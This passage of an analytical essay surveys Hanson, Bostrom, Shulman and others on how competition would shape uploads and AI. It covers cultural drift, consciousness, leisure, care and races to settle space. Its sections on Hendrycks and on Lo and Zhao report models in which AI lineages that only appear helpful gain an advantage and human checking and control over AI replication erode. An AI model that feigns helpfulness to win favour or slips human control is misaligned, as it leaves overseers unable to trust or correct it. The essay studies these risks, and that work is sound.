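Caplan also asks why employers wouldn't threaten uploads with pain. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use it today, so it probably doesn't motivate skilled workers. Caplan says they avoid it because free workers would quit, and points out that fear of execution motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. Caplan seems to be right. Hanson's own 1994 essay warns that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves. A tolerable upload economy would therefore need laws that let uploads refuse a job and protect them from being stolen, and competition alone would not supply these laws.

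Another of Caplan's objections would make Hanson's future more like Bostrom's. If employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans, Caplan expects them to pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. The uploads would then start out much less like ordinary people than Hanson suggests.

Even if the uploads were content, people could disagree about whether to welcome them. Hanson has said that adding trillions of lives worth living to the billions of human ones sounds good to him. Someone who prefers better lives to more lives has no reason to agree.

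### What selection would make our descendants want

Hanson accepts that selection would change human values, and he described where he thinks it leads in *On Evolved Values*, a December 2021 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Selection favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted as many descendants as possible in the long run. Humans do this only indirectly, through a jumble of habits and desires that can fail in new surroundings, as the desire for sex did once people had contraception.

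Hanson argues that the simple goal of having more descendants should win in a varied and changing world. He thinks our distant descendants will probably know consciously that they have this goal. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, though he has long been used to the idea.

Even if a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would continue, and it would favour whoever was best at influencing that government. This is a serious difficulty for Bostrom's plan to tax some uploads and subsidize others. The subsidy would reward uploads that lived well, but also those that were good at convincing officials they lived well or at getting the rules changed.

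Hanson saw no escape except stopping evolution or slowing it drastically. That would require a strong government over the whole civilization, and it would work only until the civilization met aliens who had kept evolving. He also thought it risked gradual decay, and that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

In the later *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who tries to make a good impression but does not set policy. Some hidden part of an agent might aim to have descendants while its conscious mind professed other values, partly to show which allies it supported. Different alliances would need different values to unite around, so he now expects evolved values to look less alien than he had thought.

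This revision is only mildly reassuring. An upload might hold music sacred because its allies did, and might really enjoy it, but its lineage would tend to lose its taste for music once the alliance stopped being useful.

A reader of the post raised a different problem by asking what these agents would want to reproduce. Nobody would be happy with a million children who were mindless frogs. To decide which creatures count as descendants, a person must already value something besides reproduction.

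### How a culture drifts

Hanson came to his more recent worry by studying falling birth rates. He traced them to about half a dozen cultural trends, including the expectation that parents will have children later and give each one a lot of attention. He wondered why so many norms had moved in the same direction at once, and concluded that the process that used to correct bad norms had broken down.

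That process is cultural evolution, in which groups with useful habits grow and other groups shrink or copy them. Discussing his essay *Beware Cultural Drift* on The Jim Rutt Show in 2024 (*Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson used "drift" for any cultural change that comes neither from selection nor from an evolved response to circumstances. If a society gave up a cruel custom after careful thought, the change would not be value drift, but it could still be cultural drift in Hanson's sense if it did nothing to help the society last.

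Hanson thinks only some kinds of habits are at risk. A company can adopt a better production method without asking anyone, so such methods spread quickly. But no single person or company can legalize a market in organs. Only Iran allows one, and the practice will spread only if other countries copy Iran. Norms that everyone in a culture must share can improve only when whole cultures compete, just as some features of a species can change only when one species replaces another.

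Companies are his best evidence for this. He told Rutt that most innovation in an industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones, and that most attempts to rescue a failing corporate culture do not work. Managers can dismiss almost anyone and stand to make a fortune if they succeed. A nation's leaders have less power over its culture and less to gain from improving it.

Hanson pictures cultures as points scattered around a moving region in which a culture can thrive. Four conditions determine whether enough cultures stay inside that region. The table compares these conditions in 1700 and today, using figures from his post *Our Big Oops* and from *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan, who writes the newsletter Nothing Human.

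| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, under one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often finished off a culture that went wrong | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates take centuries to matter |
| Change in surroundings | The world economy doubled in about 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 |
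| Change within cultures | Slow, because people tried to live as their parents had | Fast, because activists and youth movements set out to change values |

The count of cultures is very rough. Ivan objected that religious and conservative people still have more children than others, so some variety that matters to selection remains. Hanson allowed that there might be as many as ten distinct cultures today, depending on how one counts, but that is still far fewer than hundreds of thousands. The diversity that people celebrate, such as food and holidays, has little effect on whether a culture lasts.

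He also thinks much of the drift is back towards the habits of the foragers who came before farming. Farming, in his view, pushed people towards religion, hierarchy, hard work and large families, and wealth has let them return to the older habits. For *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and classify them. Of the changes since 1926 that they could classify, 89% were towards forager habits. The figures were 59% and 65% for the two preceding centuries, and 37% for 1400 to 1726. This is weak evidence, because the models both chose and classified the changes.

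A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that "drift" was the right word for change with a direction, and suggested that individuals were benefiting at the expense of their group. Also, if people evolved to relax their norms when they felt rich and safe, the return to forager habits would be an evolved response, which Hanson told Rutt was not drift. But a response that suited foragers could still ruin a modern society, so this objection weakens his choice of word more than his reason for worrying.

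### Falling fertility and its heirs

Low fertility is Hanson's main evidence that modern culture has become maladaptive. He also lists rising mental illness, drug addiction, over-regulation and excessive spending on education and medicine, but these are much harder to blame on one cause.

Hanson expects the world's population to peak and then fall. In standard economic models, new ideas depend on the amount of economic activity, so he thinks innovation could stop within 50 to 100 years. Democracy and free inquiry might then decline, because many countries became more liberal to keep up with successful liberal societies.

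The likely heirs are insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). Hanson says both have been doubling about every 20 years, as the early Christians did for three centuries before they took over the Roman Empire. He thinks these groups would also eventually become rich, merge into one culture and decline. In a later post, he warns that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

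There are now about 400,000 Amish. If they kept doubling every 20 years, there would be about 410 million in two centuries. If the rest of the world's population, now roughly 8 billion, fell by a third every 30 years, it would be about 540 million by then, so the Amish would nearly have caught up. But if the Amish doubled every 30 years instead, there would be only about 40 million. A modest change in how many children they had, or in how many left the community, would therefore delay their takeover for a long time.

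A reader of Overcoming Bias calls the forecast a "naive extrapolation" that would break down within decades. Ivan points out that strict communities constantly lose members to more relaxed ones, which could keep the mainstream populated. He says in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* that, by some counts, about 10% of Americans descend from the Mayflower Puritans, who were also once an insular, fertile group.

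The Amish have kept doubling for over a century despite these losses, so departures at today's rate do not refute Hanson. He adds, plausibly, that a shrinking mainstream would attract fewer defectors, but nobody knows how the Amish would live if there were hundreds of millions of them. The comparison with Rome is also imperfect, because the Amish gain few adult converts and early Christians gained many.

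Ivan finds the forecast about innovation even less convincing. The UN projects that the population will peak around 2080 and then decline slowly, and he has little faith in extending its projections another century or two. Hanson relies on a paper by the economist Charles Jones, who says its results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and other research institutions have made progress less dependent on population. Boyd would worry more if there were 100,000 people than if there were 10 billion. Hanson thinks Boyd does not know the relevant economics.

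Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing as the population fell, but he doubted it would arrive in time. Recent progress in AI has made that doubt hard to defend. But as Ivan notes, AI would not by itself correct a culture's norms and might make the drift worse. A society could therefore avoid the collapse Hanson warns of and still have the cultural drift he describes.

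### The remedies

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers remedies at three levels. People could try to reverse particular trends, restore the conditions that cultural evolution needs, or build better institutions for choosing norms.

Restoring the conditions would be painful. Splitting the world into many small, insular groups would bring back variety, but it would slow innovation and be hard to enforce. More poverty, war and disease would strengthen selection but would do obvious harm. AIs or uploads on Malthusian wages would also face strong selection, though Hanson thinks this would help only if they were free to develop cultures independent of ours. He therefore sees the upload economy that Bostrom fears as a possible part of the solution.

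He also suggests letting businesses run more of life, because businesses still face strong selection. His most extreme example is a for-profit orphanage that could sell the children it raised when they turned 18. He told Ivan that such firms would make a lot of children and would ignore fashionable ideas about parenting if doing so was profitable. He knows that this would be slavery and that most people would hate it. He prefers a different remedy but thinks this one belongs on the list.

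In 2026 he proposed a less brutal approach, in which governments would use decision markets to choose the policies most likely to meet their goals. In these markets, people bet on what a policy would achieve. Large states would hold sacred a goal they could not reach if civilization collapsed, while smaller ones might aim directly at their own long-term survival. According to The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), several cryptocurrency organizations and an Indian health agency are testing Hanson's system of government by prediction market. Those trials may show whether the markets lead to good decisions, but they will not show whether a whole country would keep the same goal for centuries.

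### Where Hanson and Bostrom part

Hanson and Bostrom agree that human desires are out of balance with modern conditions. In 1994 Hanson called the conflict between modern values and maximal growth a "temporary aberration". Bostrom thinks that some of what people now enjoy may depend on this imbalance, and wants to protect it from selection. Hanson now fears that the imbalance will bring down civilization before selection corrects it, and wants selection to work properly again.

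Bostrom and Hanson would therefore judge a single world culture very differently. For Bostrom, it could be a singleton that ended the competition. Hanson believes that the world's elites already share one culture and that this is a large part of the problem. When a peasant culture adopted a disastrous marriage custom, its neighbours replaced it. A worldwide culture, or Bostrom's singleton, would have no neighbours to replace it if it made a serious mistake.

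Hanson and Bostrom could both be right, because a civilization could suffer from too little selection for centuries and then suddenly from too much. Cultural drift threatens people who reproduce slowly and live in peace, while Bostrom's scenarios begin once minds can copy themselves in days. Hanson used to expect uploads within a century or so but now thinks a decline may delay them.

Bostrom's and Hanson's remedies are similar in some ways. Bostrom would let evolution continue but change which traits succeed. In a note added to *On Evolved Values*, Hanson grants that there might be a stable arrangement in which the agents that reproduced most also served some other set of values, though he doubts that it would last. Ivan describes Hanson's preferred solution as "a quite extreme change in global governance", which would also fit Bostrom's. But Bostrom would use that power to protect conscious,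 enjoyable lives, while Hanson would use it mainly to keep a culture adaptive.

### Surviving and being worth saving

A trait can be adaptive without being good, like the deadliness of the germ in Bostrom's plague example. Likewise, Hanson's orphanages might raise more children than any family could and still be monstrous.

Hanson values open inquiry most in modern culture, and he regrets that that culture's likely heirs do not share this value. He does not claim that whatever survives is good. But he replies to people who do not care whether their behaviour is adaptive that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants must have descendants.

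That is true, but it makes survival a condition of success, not a measure of it. The point also applies only to what people hope to achieve through a lineage. A childless musician can give pleasure to thousands of living people. Monks preserved Roman books after the empire fell, although Hanson points out that much was lost because it offended the new rulers or was useless in a smaller economy.

Ivan sees something circular in Hanson's position. Hanson wants to save parts of modern culture from selection, but he also thinks modern culture is dying because it resists selection. Hanson answers that people should give up on saving everything, choose the few things they care about most, and combine them with habits that help a group last, so that the group carries both into the future. For instance, people who love open inquiry might try to make it part of a community with large families.

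This could work for values that help a group compete or hinder it only slightly. But if consciousness or enjoyment held a lineage back, selection would tend to remove it from the combination, and the surviving descendants might be worth no more than Bostrom's plague.

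## Whether consciousness, leisure and care would be a competitive burden

Bostrom and Alexander suspect that consciousness, leisure and care for others would put software minds at a competitive disadvantage. Each claim needs its own argument, because a worker could be conscious and never rest, and a machine could help people without feeling anything.

### Consciousness

Natural selection acts on what creatures do, so it can favour consciousness only if consciousness changes behaviour. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, apply this to the philosophers' "zombie", an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. If the pain of a burn is what makes an animal avoid fire afterwards, an animal that felt no pain would keep getting burnt, so it would not behave like a normal animal. If feelings don't affect behaviour, they will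 last only as long as the kind of brain that happens to produce them.

Fitch and colleagues expect consciousness to have several functions. For example, pleasure and pain may let an animal compare very different needs. An antelope that is thirsty, hungry and close to a lion can do only one thing next, and how good or bad each option feels could determine what it does.

Even so, a software mind might do the same job differently. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, suggests that an advanced AI might use an explicit utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, instead of anything like pleasure or pain. Customers who wanted good decisions would have no reason to pay extra for an AI that felt something while making them.

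Theories of consciousness disagree about whether such a mind would be conscious anyway. *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access* (2026) describes workspace theories, in which many specialized processes run in parallel and information becomes conscious when the mind selects, amplifies and widely broadcasts it. Any mind with many specialist parts needs some way to share urgent information among them, so evolution would tend to keep a workspace. But it might not in Bostrom's economy of rented modules, where prices and contracts could coordinate the specialists instead.

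The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks a workspace is useful but not enough for feeling. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), he argues that feeling evolved long after the workspace. His model for a mind without feeling is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see. He also studied Helen, a monkey who could still use sight to guide fairly complex behaviour after surgeons removed her visual cortex. Humphrey thinks feeling helps an animal by making its experiences matter to it. If he is right, a software mind that had some other reason to take its work seriously might not need feelings.

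Integrated information theory equates consciousness with how far a system's parts work as a single whole, which implies that two systems can behave identically even though only one is conscious. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". If so, people would lose their consciousness when they uploaded, before they had competed with anyone, though the uploads would still say they felt fine.

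Uploads might stay conscious on hardware wired more like a brain, and then it would matter whether integration put them at a competitive disadvantage. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) discusses a simple integrated system and an unintegrated one that does exactly the same thing with more components. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, report a similar result for simulated creatures that evolved to catch or avoid falling blocks. Those with integrated brains did better because they fitted more mechanisms into the same number of nodes and connections. Tononi and Koch use such results to explain why evolution produced conscious brains. But this advantage may matter less in a data centre, which could keep adding components as long as they were cheap, than in a skull, which has room for only so many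 neurons.

Animals may also need awareness for a reason that machines don't share. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, point out that brains use some of the same circuits to see things and to imagine them, and that these circuits can trigger old reflexes. A small mammal that imagines a predator while planning its route has to know the predator isn't there, or it may flee. Engineers could build a planner without those reflexes, so Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that machines could be arbitrarily intelligent without this awareness.

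They define awareness narrowly, as the ability to tell the present moment apart from the past and the imagined. They may underestimate how much machines need this ability, since a robot that confused its plans with its camera images would also get into trouble. An upload would inherit the reflexes along with the rest of the brain, at least until someone edited them out.

Consciousness might also disappear because a mind no longer needed it or because engineers avoided it. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider notes that people need conscious attention mostly for new tasks, while an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs it. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might therefore drop it to save effort. This argument applies better to a mind without rivals than to one in a competitive economy, where rivals would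 keep producing surprises. Schneider also expects companies to avoid building conscious machines for fear of being accused of slavery.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) recommends designing AI so that no theory of consciousness could apply to it, partly so that machines would develop as humanity's helpers and not its replacements. This would prevent machine suffering, but if such machines displaced people anyway, they would leave a world in which nobody felt anything.

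### A Disneyland with no children

Bostrom calls a technologically advanced world with no conscious beings "a Disneyland with no children". In *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), Alexander looks for a way consciousness might come back.

He imagines the economy's final stage as a swarm of tiny, very fast agents that act almost entirely on reflex. Any agent that put a principle above profit died out long ago. The survivors are so predictable that an outside observer might mistake their trade for a new kind of physics. Complicated patterns could form in that trade, as they do in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Some patterns in the game can copy themselves. If patterns in the economy did so too, they might evolve and eventually become intelligent, without requiring any agent to make an unprofitable choice.

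Alexander warns that the essay descends into "total crackpottery", and the hope it offers is very faint. The patterns might copy themselves without becoming conscious. If they did become conscious, they would be new beings with no connection to anything people had valued, and Alexander admits that they might fall into the same trap. The essay does show that an economy of mindless parts need not stay mindless at every level, but this would not save the minds that had already disappeared.

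### Whether efficient work would be fun

An upload can enjoy its work without having any leisure. Leisure uses computing time that could go to paid work, but enjoying the work may use no extra time.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against guessing how uploads would feel by imagining ourselves in their place. Their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated market, owners would choose the most profitable mood, so uploads' happiness would depend on whether it made them more productive.

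Bostrom cites surveys in which people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which is a little encouraging. Moderate happiness may help people function, and if so, it might also help minds like ours. But what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna might not help a modified upload in an office. People may also have evolved to be cheerful because cheerfulness showed others they were healthy and well liked, and an upload might have no use for such a signal.

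Bostrom suggests that cheerful workers might be too prone to creative leaps for most employers, and that workers anxious to avoid mistakes might be more productive. He imagines someone who is running uphill on a treadmill and whose next break, 49 years away, will also be their death. But the most productive mood for most jobs might instead be "joyful eagerness", and virtual palaces and beaches would be cheap to provide. Hanson makes a similar point about comfort in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*. Another reader replies that uploads who cared about their surroundings would lose out to uploads who ignored them. Hanson answers that a place can be luxurious without being distracting.

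Bostrom does not claim to know which mood competition would favor. He wants someone to be able to intervene if the uploads' lives become miserable, and the uploads to be able to choose death if their lives stay that way. An unregulated market might provide neither safeguard, especially if miserable workers were profitable.

### Workers who last an hour

The outlook for leisure is worse. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to get far more work out of an upload:

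1. Save the upload's state regularly and find the moment when it was most productive.
2. When a short task comes in, start a copy from that saved state.
3. Delete the copy when it finishes, and use the hardware to run a fresh copy for the next task.
4. If a task needs preparation, let one copy learn the material, save it again, and divide the work among copies of the new version.

Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose an ordinary upload sleeps for eight hours a day, relaxes for eight, and works for eight at 60% of its best pace. It does the equivalent of 4.8 hours of peak work in 24 hours of computing. The same hardware running fresh copies all day would do nearly 24 hours of peak work, almost five times as much.

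Once copying had driven the price of peak work down to the cost of hardware, the ordinary upload would earn enough each day to pay for 4.8 hours of computing but would owe rent for 24 hours. It could survive only by drawing on savings, receiving charity, or accepting Shulman's method.

The method works only with copies that accept deletion. A copy that badly wanted to live might spend its hour trying to escape. Selection would therefore favour the relaxed attitude to deletion that Hanson predicted. Shulman thinks some people already have suitable views. Some believe that they survive as long as someone with their memories and character does. Others might be willing to die for a cause, as a soldier is, and to do so millions of times if other copies could carry on their lives. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when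 a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

Owners could strengthen this willingness by training thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the one that worked best and deleting the rest. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a lineage whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, and expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market.

Selection could remove nearly all leisure from a superorganism without removing its members' taste for it. Copies might be most productive if they were made from an upload saved just after a holiday. If one upload rested for a week and a million copies of it then worked for an hour each, the upload and its copies would together spend less than 0.02% of their time resting. Yet every copy would remember the holiday and feel refreshed.

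The method suits short tasks such as checking an invoice better than work such as getting to know a patient over several years, because deleting a copy destroys what it has just learned. A lineage could save the more experienced version, but that version would then have to keep running, and as a copy of a human brain it might need sleep and variety. Long projects could therefore leave room for some rest, though that room might shrink as owners learned to edit fatigue and boredom out of their workers.

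### When care pays

Members of a superorganism would look after each other extremely well. Whether they would care about anyone else depends on why natural selection favors care, and biologists have three main explanations for how helping others can persist under selection.

Kinship is one reason care can evolve. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when the benefit to them, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, exceeds the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Exact copies have a relatedness of one, so the benefit only has to exceed the cost. Copying should therefore strengthen care within a lineage, but it does not favor care for outsiders.

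Shulman illustrates the possible danger with a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would be horrified by those losses, but a superorganism could replace its dead members by copying the survivors.

Repeated dealings can also make care an advantage. Suppose two traders each earn 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a cheat who meets an honest trader earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If they meet only once, each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. But if a trader who has been cheated never trusts the cheat again, honesty earns more as long as there is more than a 50% chance of another meeting after each deal. A copy that will be deleted in an hour has no future dealings to protect, but its lineage does, so honesty could still be an advantage if customers could tell which lineage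 they were dealing with.

The remaining explanation is competition between groups. Cheats earn more than honest traders within a mixed group, but each member of an all-honest group earns 3, while each member of an all-cheat group earns only 1. Honest groups can therefore grow faster, provided cheats do not keep moving in. This pressure favoring honesty ends when one group has no rivals left, as under a singleton.

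Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that such mechanisms would make AI systems kind to people and argues they might backfire. He points out that a population of pure altruists is unstable because selfish newcomers exploit it, so kindness has to be selective to last. AI systems might have little reason to include humans.

Outside enforcement, such as a court, can stop selection from removing honest people, as with the fish farms. But if the court makes every trader deal honestly, honest people and would-be cheats both earn 3, so selection no longer favours honesty. Honesty could then become rare by chance without anyone noticing until the court failed.

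### Moral AI that uses up its own customers

Some protections work even less well because they bind only the people who choose them. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model a population in which people meet random strangers, once each, and let AI agents act for them. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to cheating a cooperative partner. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

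Everyone chooses between a "moral" AI that can only cooperate and an unconstrained AI that can also cheat, and each side sees the other's choice. In Ao and Wu's example, the payoffs are those of the two traders, and mutual cooperation gives a conditional cooperator satisfaction worth another 3. Without moral AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. If there are fewer of them, everyone may as well cheat, and everyone earns 1, so selection has no effect.

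Suppose conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population when moral AI arrives. According to Ao and Wu's equations, 70% of them will adopt it. The other cooperators then cooperate with anyone who has a moral AI, and selfish people cheat everyone. The table shows the average material earnings.

| Group | Before moral AI | After moral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish people | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Cooperators who use moral AI | 1.00 | 1.20 |
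| Cooperators who use unconstrained AI | 1.00 | 1.56 |

Moral AI makes everyone better off, but selfish people gain the most. If people who earn more pass on their preferences more often, the share of cooperators will fall from 40% towards about 17%. By then nobody will use moral AI, and everyone will cheat again. Without moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40%.

Small changes to the assumptions make little difference to the result. If people could see a stranger's AI only 80% of the time, the decline would stop at about 21% instead of 17%, because an unseen commitment is worth less and cooperators would give it up sooner. If the moral AI let its user cheat 10% of the time, the decline would continue to about 16%. A right to refuse to deal with others makes more difference. Everyone might then adopt moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who had not, in which case both types would earn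 the same and selection would stop. But selfish people could still do better in other possible outcomes.

Ao and Wu leave out most of what normally sustains care. The strangers in their model are unrelated, never meet again and do not belong to competing groups. Ao and Wu cite work showing that cooperative people can do well if they mostly deal with each other. Their model therefore applies poorly to a village or a family firm. It fits a huge anonymous market much better, and the economy of short-lived uploads could be such a market.

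### AI systems that need people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) asks when selection among AI systems would favour helping humans. In the paper's model, the copies of an AI system form a lineage. During each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either spends all its resources on making more copies or gives up some of those resources to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the helpful behaviour "alignment".

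A helpful lineage gains an advantage only if people treat helpers better, because its selfish rivals benefit just as much from a richer humanity. Lo and Zhao focus on rescue after a breakdown. Copies share software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all, and people might then restore mainly the copies that had helped them. Helping people would work like insurance, putting a lineage at a disadvantage in normal times but benefiting it after a failure.

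Suppose failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. If people always recognize helpers, and the lineage cannot restore its copies without people, selection favours helping 20% of the time. If people judge correctly less than about 85% of the time, selection favours never helping. It also favours never helping once the lineage can do about a fifth as much as people can to restore its copies, however well people judge. People could get more help by also rewarding helpers in normal times. If the extra reward made up for the resources used in helping, selection would favour helping all the time.

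Lo and Zhao identify several ways in which alignment could erode:

- A lineage might find it cheaper to invest in its own recovery than to earn rescue by helping.
- The AI population might grow until people could do little for each copy.
- People might stop checking which systems were helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.
- Human control over which systems spread might end.

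The loss of human checking is a form of selection among humans. People who left the checking to others would do better than those who did it, and might eventually replace them.

Once human control had ended, how quickly alignment faded would depend on whether people still favoured helpful AIs. Suppose people rewarded all copies alike, helping reduced a lineage's growth by 5% per AI cycle, and there were 50 cycles in a human generation. The size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a selfish one would then fall to about 8% of its starting value within one generation. If people still favoured helpers, the decline would take much longer. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of this case, alignment typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to its long-run level.

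Harsh penalties are not a reliable substitute for rewards. In one example, people misjudge 10% of copies and restrict the spread of those they consider selfish. Genuine helpfulness wins only if the penalty cuts a copy's replication by between about 12% and 56%. Selfishness remains an advantage if the penalty is weaker, while a stronger penalty favours copies that only look helpful, because people sometimes punish real helpers by mistake.

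Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the numbers. The AI systems in their model inherit fixed tendencies and do not plan ahead, and they leave out the companies that decide which systems to build and sell. Lo and Zhao also define alignment by behaviour alone, so a lineage that helped people only because it might need rescuing would count as aligned, though few people would say that it cared about them.

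### How exposed each good is

Leisure is the most likely of the three to be a burden. It takes up hardware that could be earning money, and a lineage using Shulman's method could keep the benefits of rest while hardly ever resting. Some leisure might survive in long jobs that depend on experience. Enjoyment is more likely to survive because it need not take any time, but only if the most productive mood is pleasant.

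Care would probably become narrower. Copying favours devotion to one's own lineage, and honesty towards outsiders can be an advantage when they can recognize the lineage and choose to deal with someone else. Neither pressure would favour concern for people who have nothing to offer in return, and most present humans might eventually be in that position.

Whether consciousness would be a competitive burden is an open question. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* treats its usefulness as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that there is no definitive answer. If consciousness comes with every efficient way of coordinating a complex mind, competition will preserve it. If it depends on features of brains that software can do without, it has no such protection. Its loss would also be harder to notice than the loss of leisure or care, since an upload that no longer felt anything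 might still complain about having no time off.

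## Whether caring about other things means losing the race

People who value leisure and care are at a disadvantage mainly if they insist on having them while they compete, and they can choose to wait. An upload that rests today falls behind, but one that plans to rest only after the competition ends might lose almost nothing. Writers on this possibility have mostly discussed races to settle space, because such a race might end.

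### Hanson's race for the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a civilization spreading through space. Most of space is nearly empty, but scattered "oases", such as stars, have useful resources. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land there gets it. Hanson also assumes that colonists want different things, that colonies make their own decisions, and that the process has already gone on for a very long time.

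Under these assumptions, selection at the frontier favours the highest average speed that a lineage can sustain without dying out. That speed is x/T, where x is the distance seeds travel and T is the time between one landing and the next, including the years a colony spends growing before it launches anything.

Suppose each colony in one lineage grows for 50 years, then launches seeds that fly 100 light years at half the speed of light. The flight takes 200 years, so the lineage advances 100 light years every 250 years. A second lineage does the same, except that each colony spends ten extra years on music and philosophy before launching. After 100,000 years, the second lineage is about 1,500 light years behind, and other colonists have already taken the best oases ahead of it.

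The same pressure explains why colonists burn resources. If colonies launch more seeds than they need for one to survive the journey, some colony can trade the spare seeds for speed by launching sooner or sending its seeds farther. Its descendants then become the new frontier. This continues until, on average, only one seed from each colony survives to settle another oasis. Colonies grow enormously, but nearly all the seeds they launch perish on the way.

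Colonies would also devote a great deal of resources to making tougher seeds. If the risk per light year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives, halving that risk lets one in a million survive. A colony should therefore be willing to use a million times as many resources on each seed.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks. Colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and move on, and those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. He wanted to know whether such a wave could already have passed our solar system, given how much unused matter and starlight astronomers can see. The title suggests that colonists would waste most of the universe, but the paper never estimates what fraction they would burn, and they could leave most of it untouched.

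Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He expects life at the frontier to be as hard as it is for most wild animals, with few luxuries, but he thinks the colonists could still find happiness in it.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Hanson's model seems to imply that the Locusts will take nearly everything.

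Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians can travel almost exactly as fast and create the happy lives afterwards. Any seed needs a computer, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge. An instruction to create good lives at the end might add one part in a billion to that store, and the store is only a small part of the seed. The instruction could even be an order to obey messages that arrive later.

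He suggests that the extra load might slow a seed by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Variations in the distance between stars would matter far more.

The Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed at first too, since reaching more galaxies would allow more good lives later. They would stop as the empty space ran out, because extra speed would then gain them nothing. Even if they ended up with only half the universe, that could be half as good as having all of it.

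How much this helps depends on the size of the penalty. The table shows how far a slower civilization would fall behind, and how far it could travel before losing a head start of 10 light years.

| Speed penalty | Distance behind after 10 billion light years | Distance at which a 10-light-year head start runs out |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 10 trillion light years |
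| One part in a billion | 10 light years | 10 billion light years |
| One part in a million | 10,000 light years | 10 million light years |
| One part in a hundred | 100 million light years | 1,000 light years |

Shulman's reply therefore works only if the race is finite. In an endless universe full of unclaimed resources, even a penalty of one part in a trillion would eventually make the Eudaimonians lose, because the Locusts would get ahead and surround them. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit at roughly 15 billion light years. Over that distance, a 10-light-year head start outweighs any penalty smaller than about one part in 1.5 billion.

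The reply also depends on faithful copying. If seeds had a 1% chance per generation of losing the instruction to make people happy, nearly all would eventually lose it, much as the uploads gradually lost interest in everything but work. With a one-in-a-million chance, 99.9% would still carry it after 1,000 generations. Error checking makes such a low rate more realistic for computers than for living things. The Locusts still have a small advantage, because selection weeds out Locust seeds that mutate and slow down but will never restore a lost instruction to make people happy.

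Finally, the Eudaimonians must be able to hold their territory once they stop racing. Hanson assumes in his 2008 account that they could, because sending an invasion force between stars would use more resources than it could capture. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources to leave an invader with a loss. That threat would deter an invader who wanted the resources, but not one who only wanted the defenders gone.

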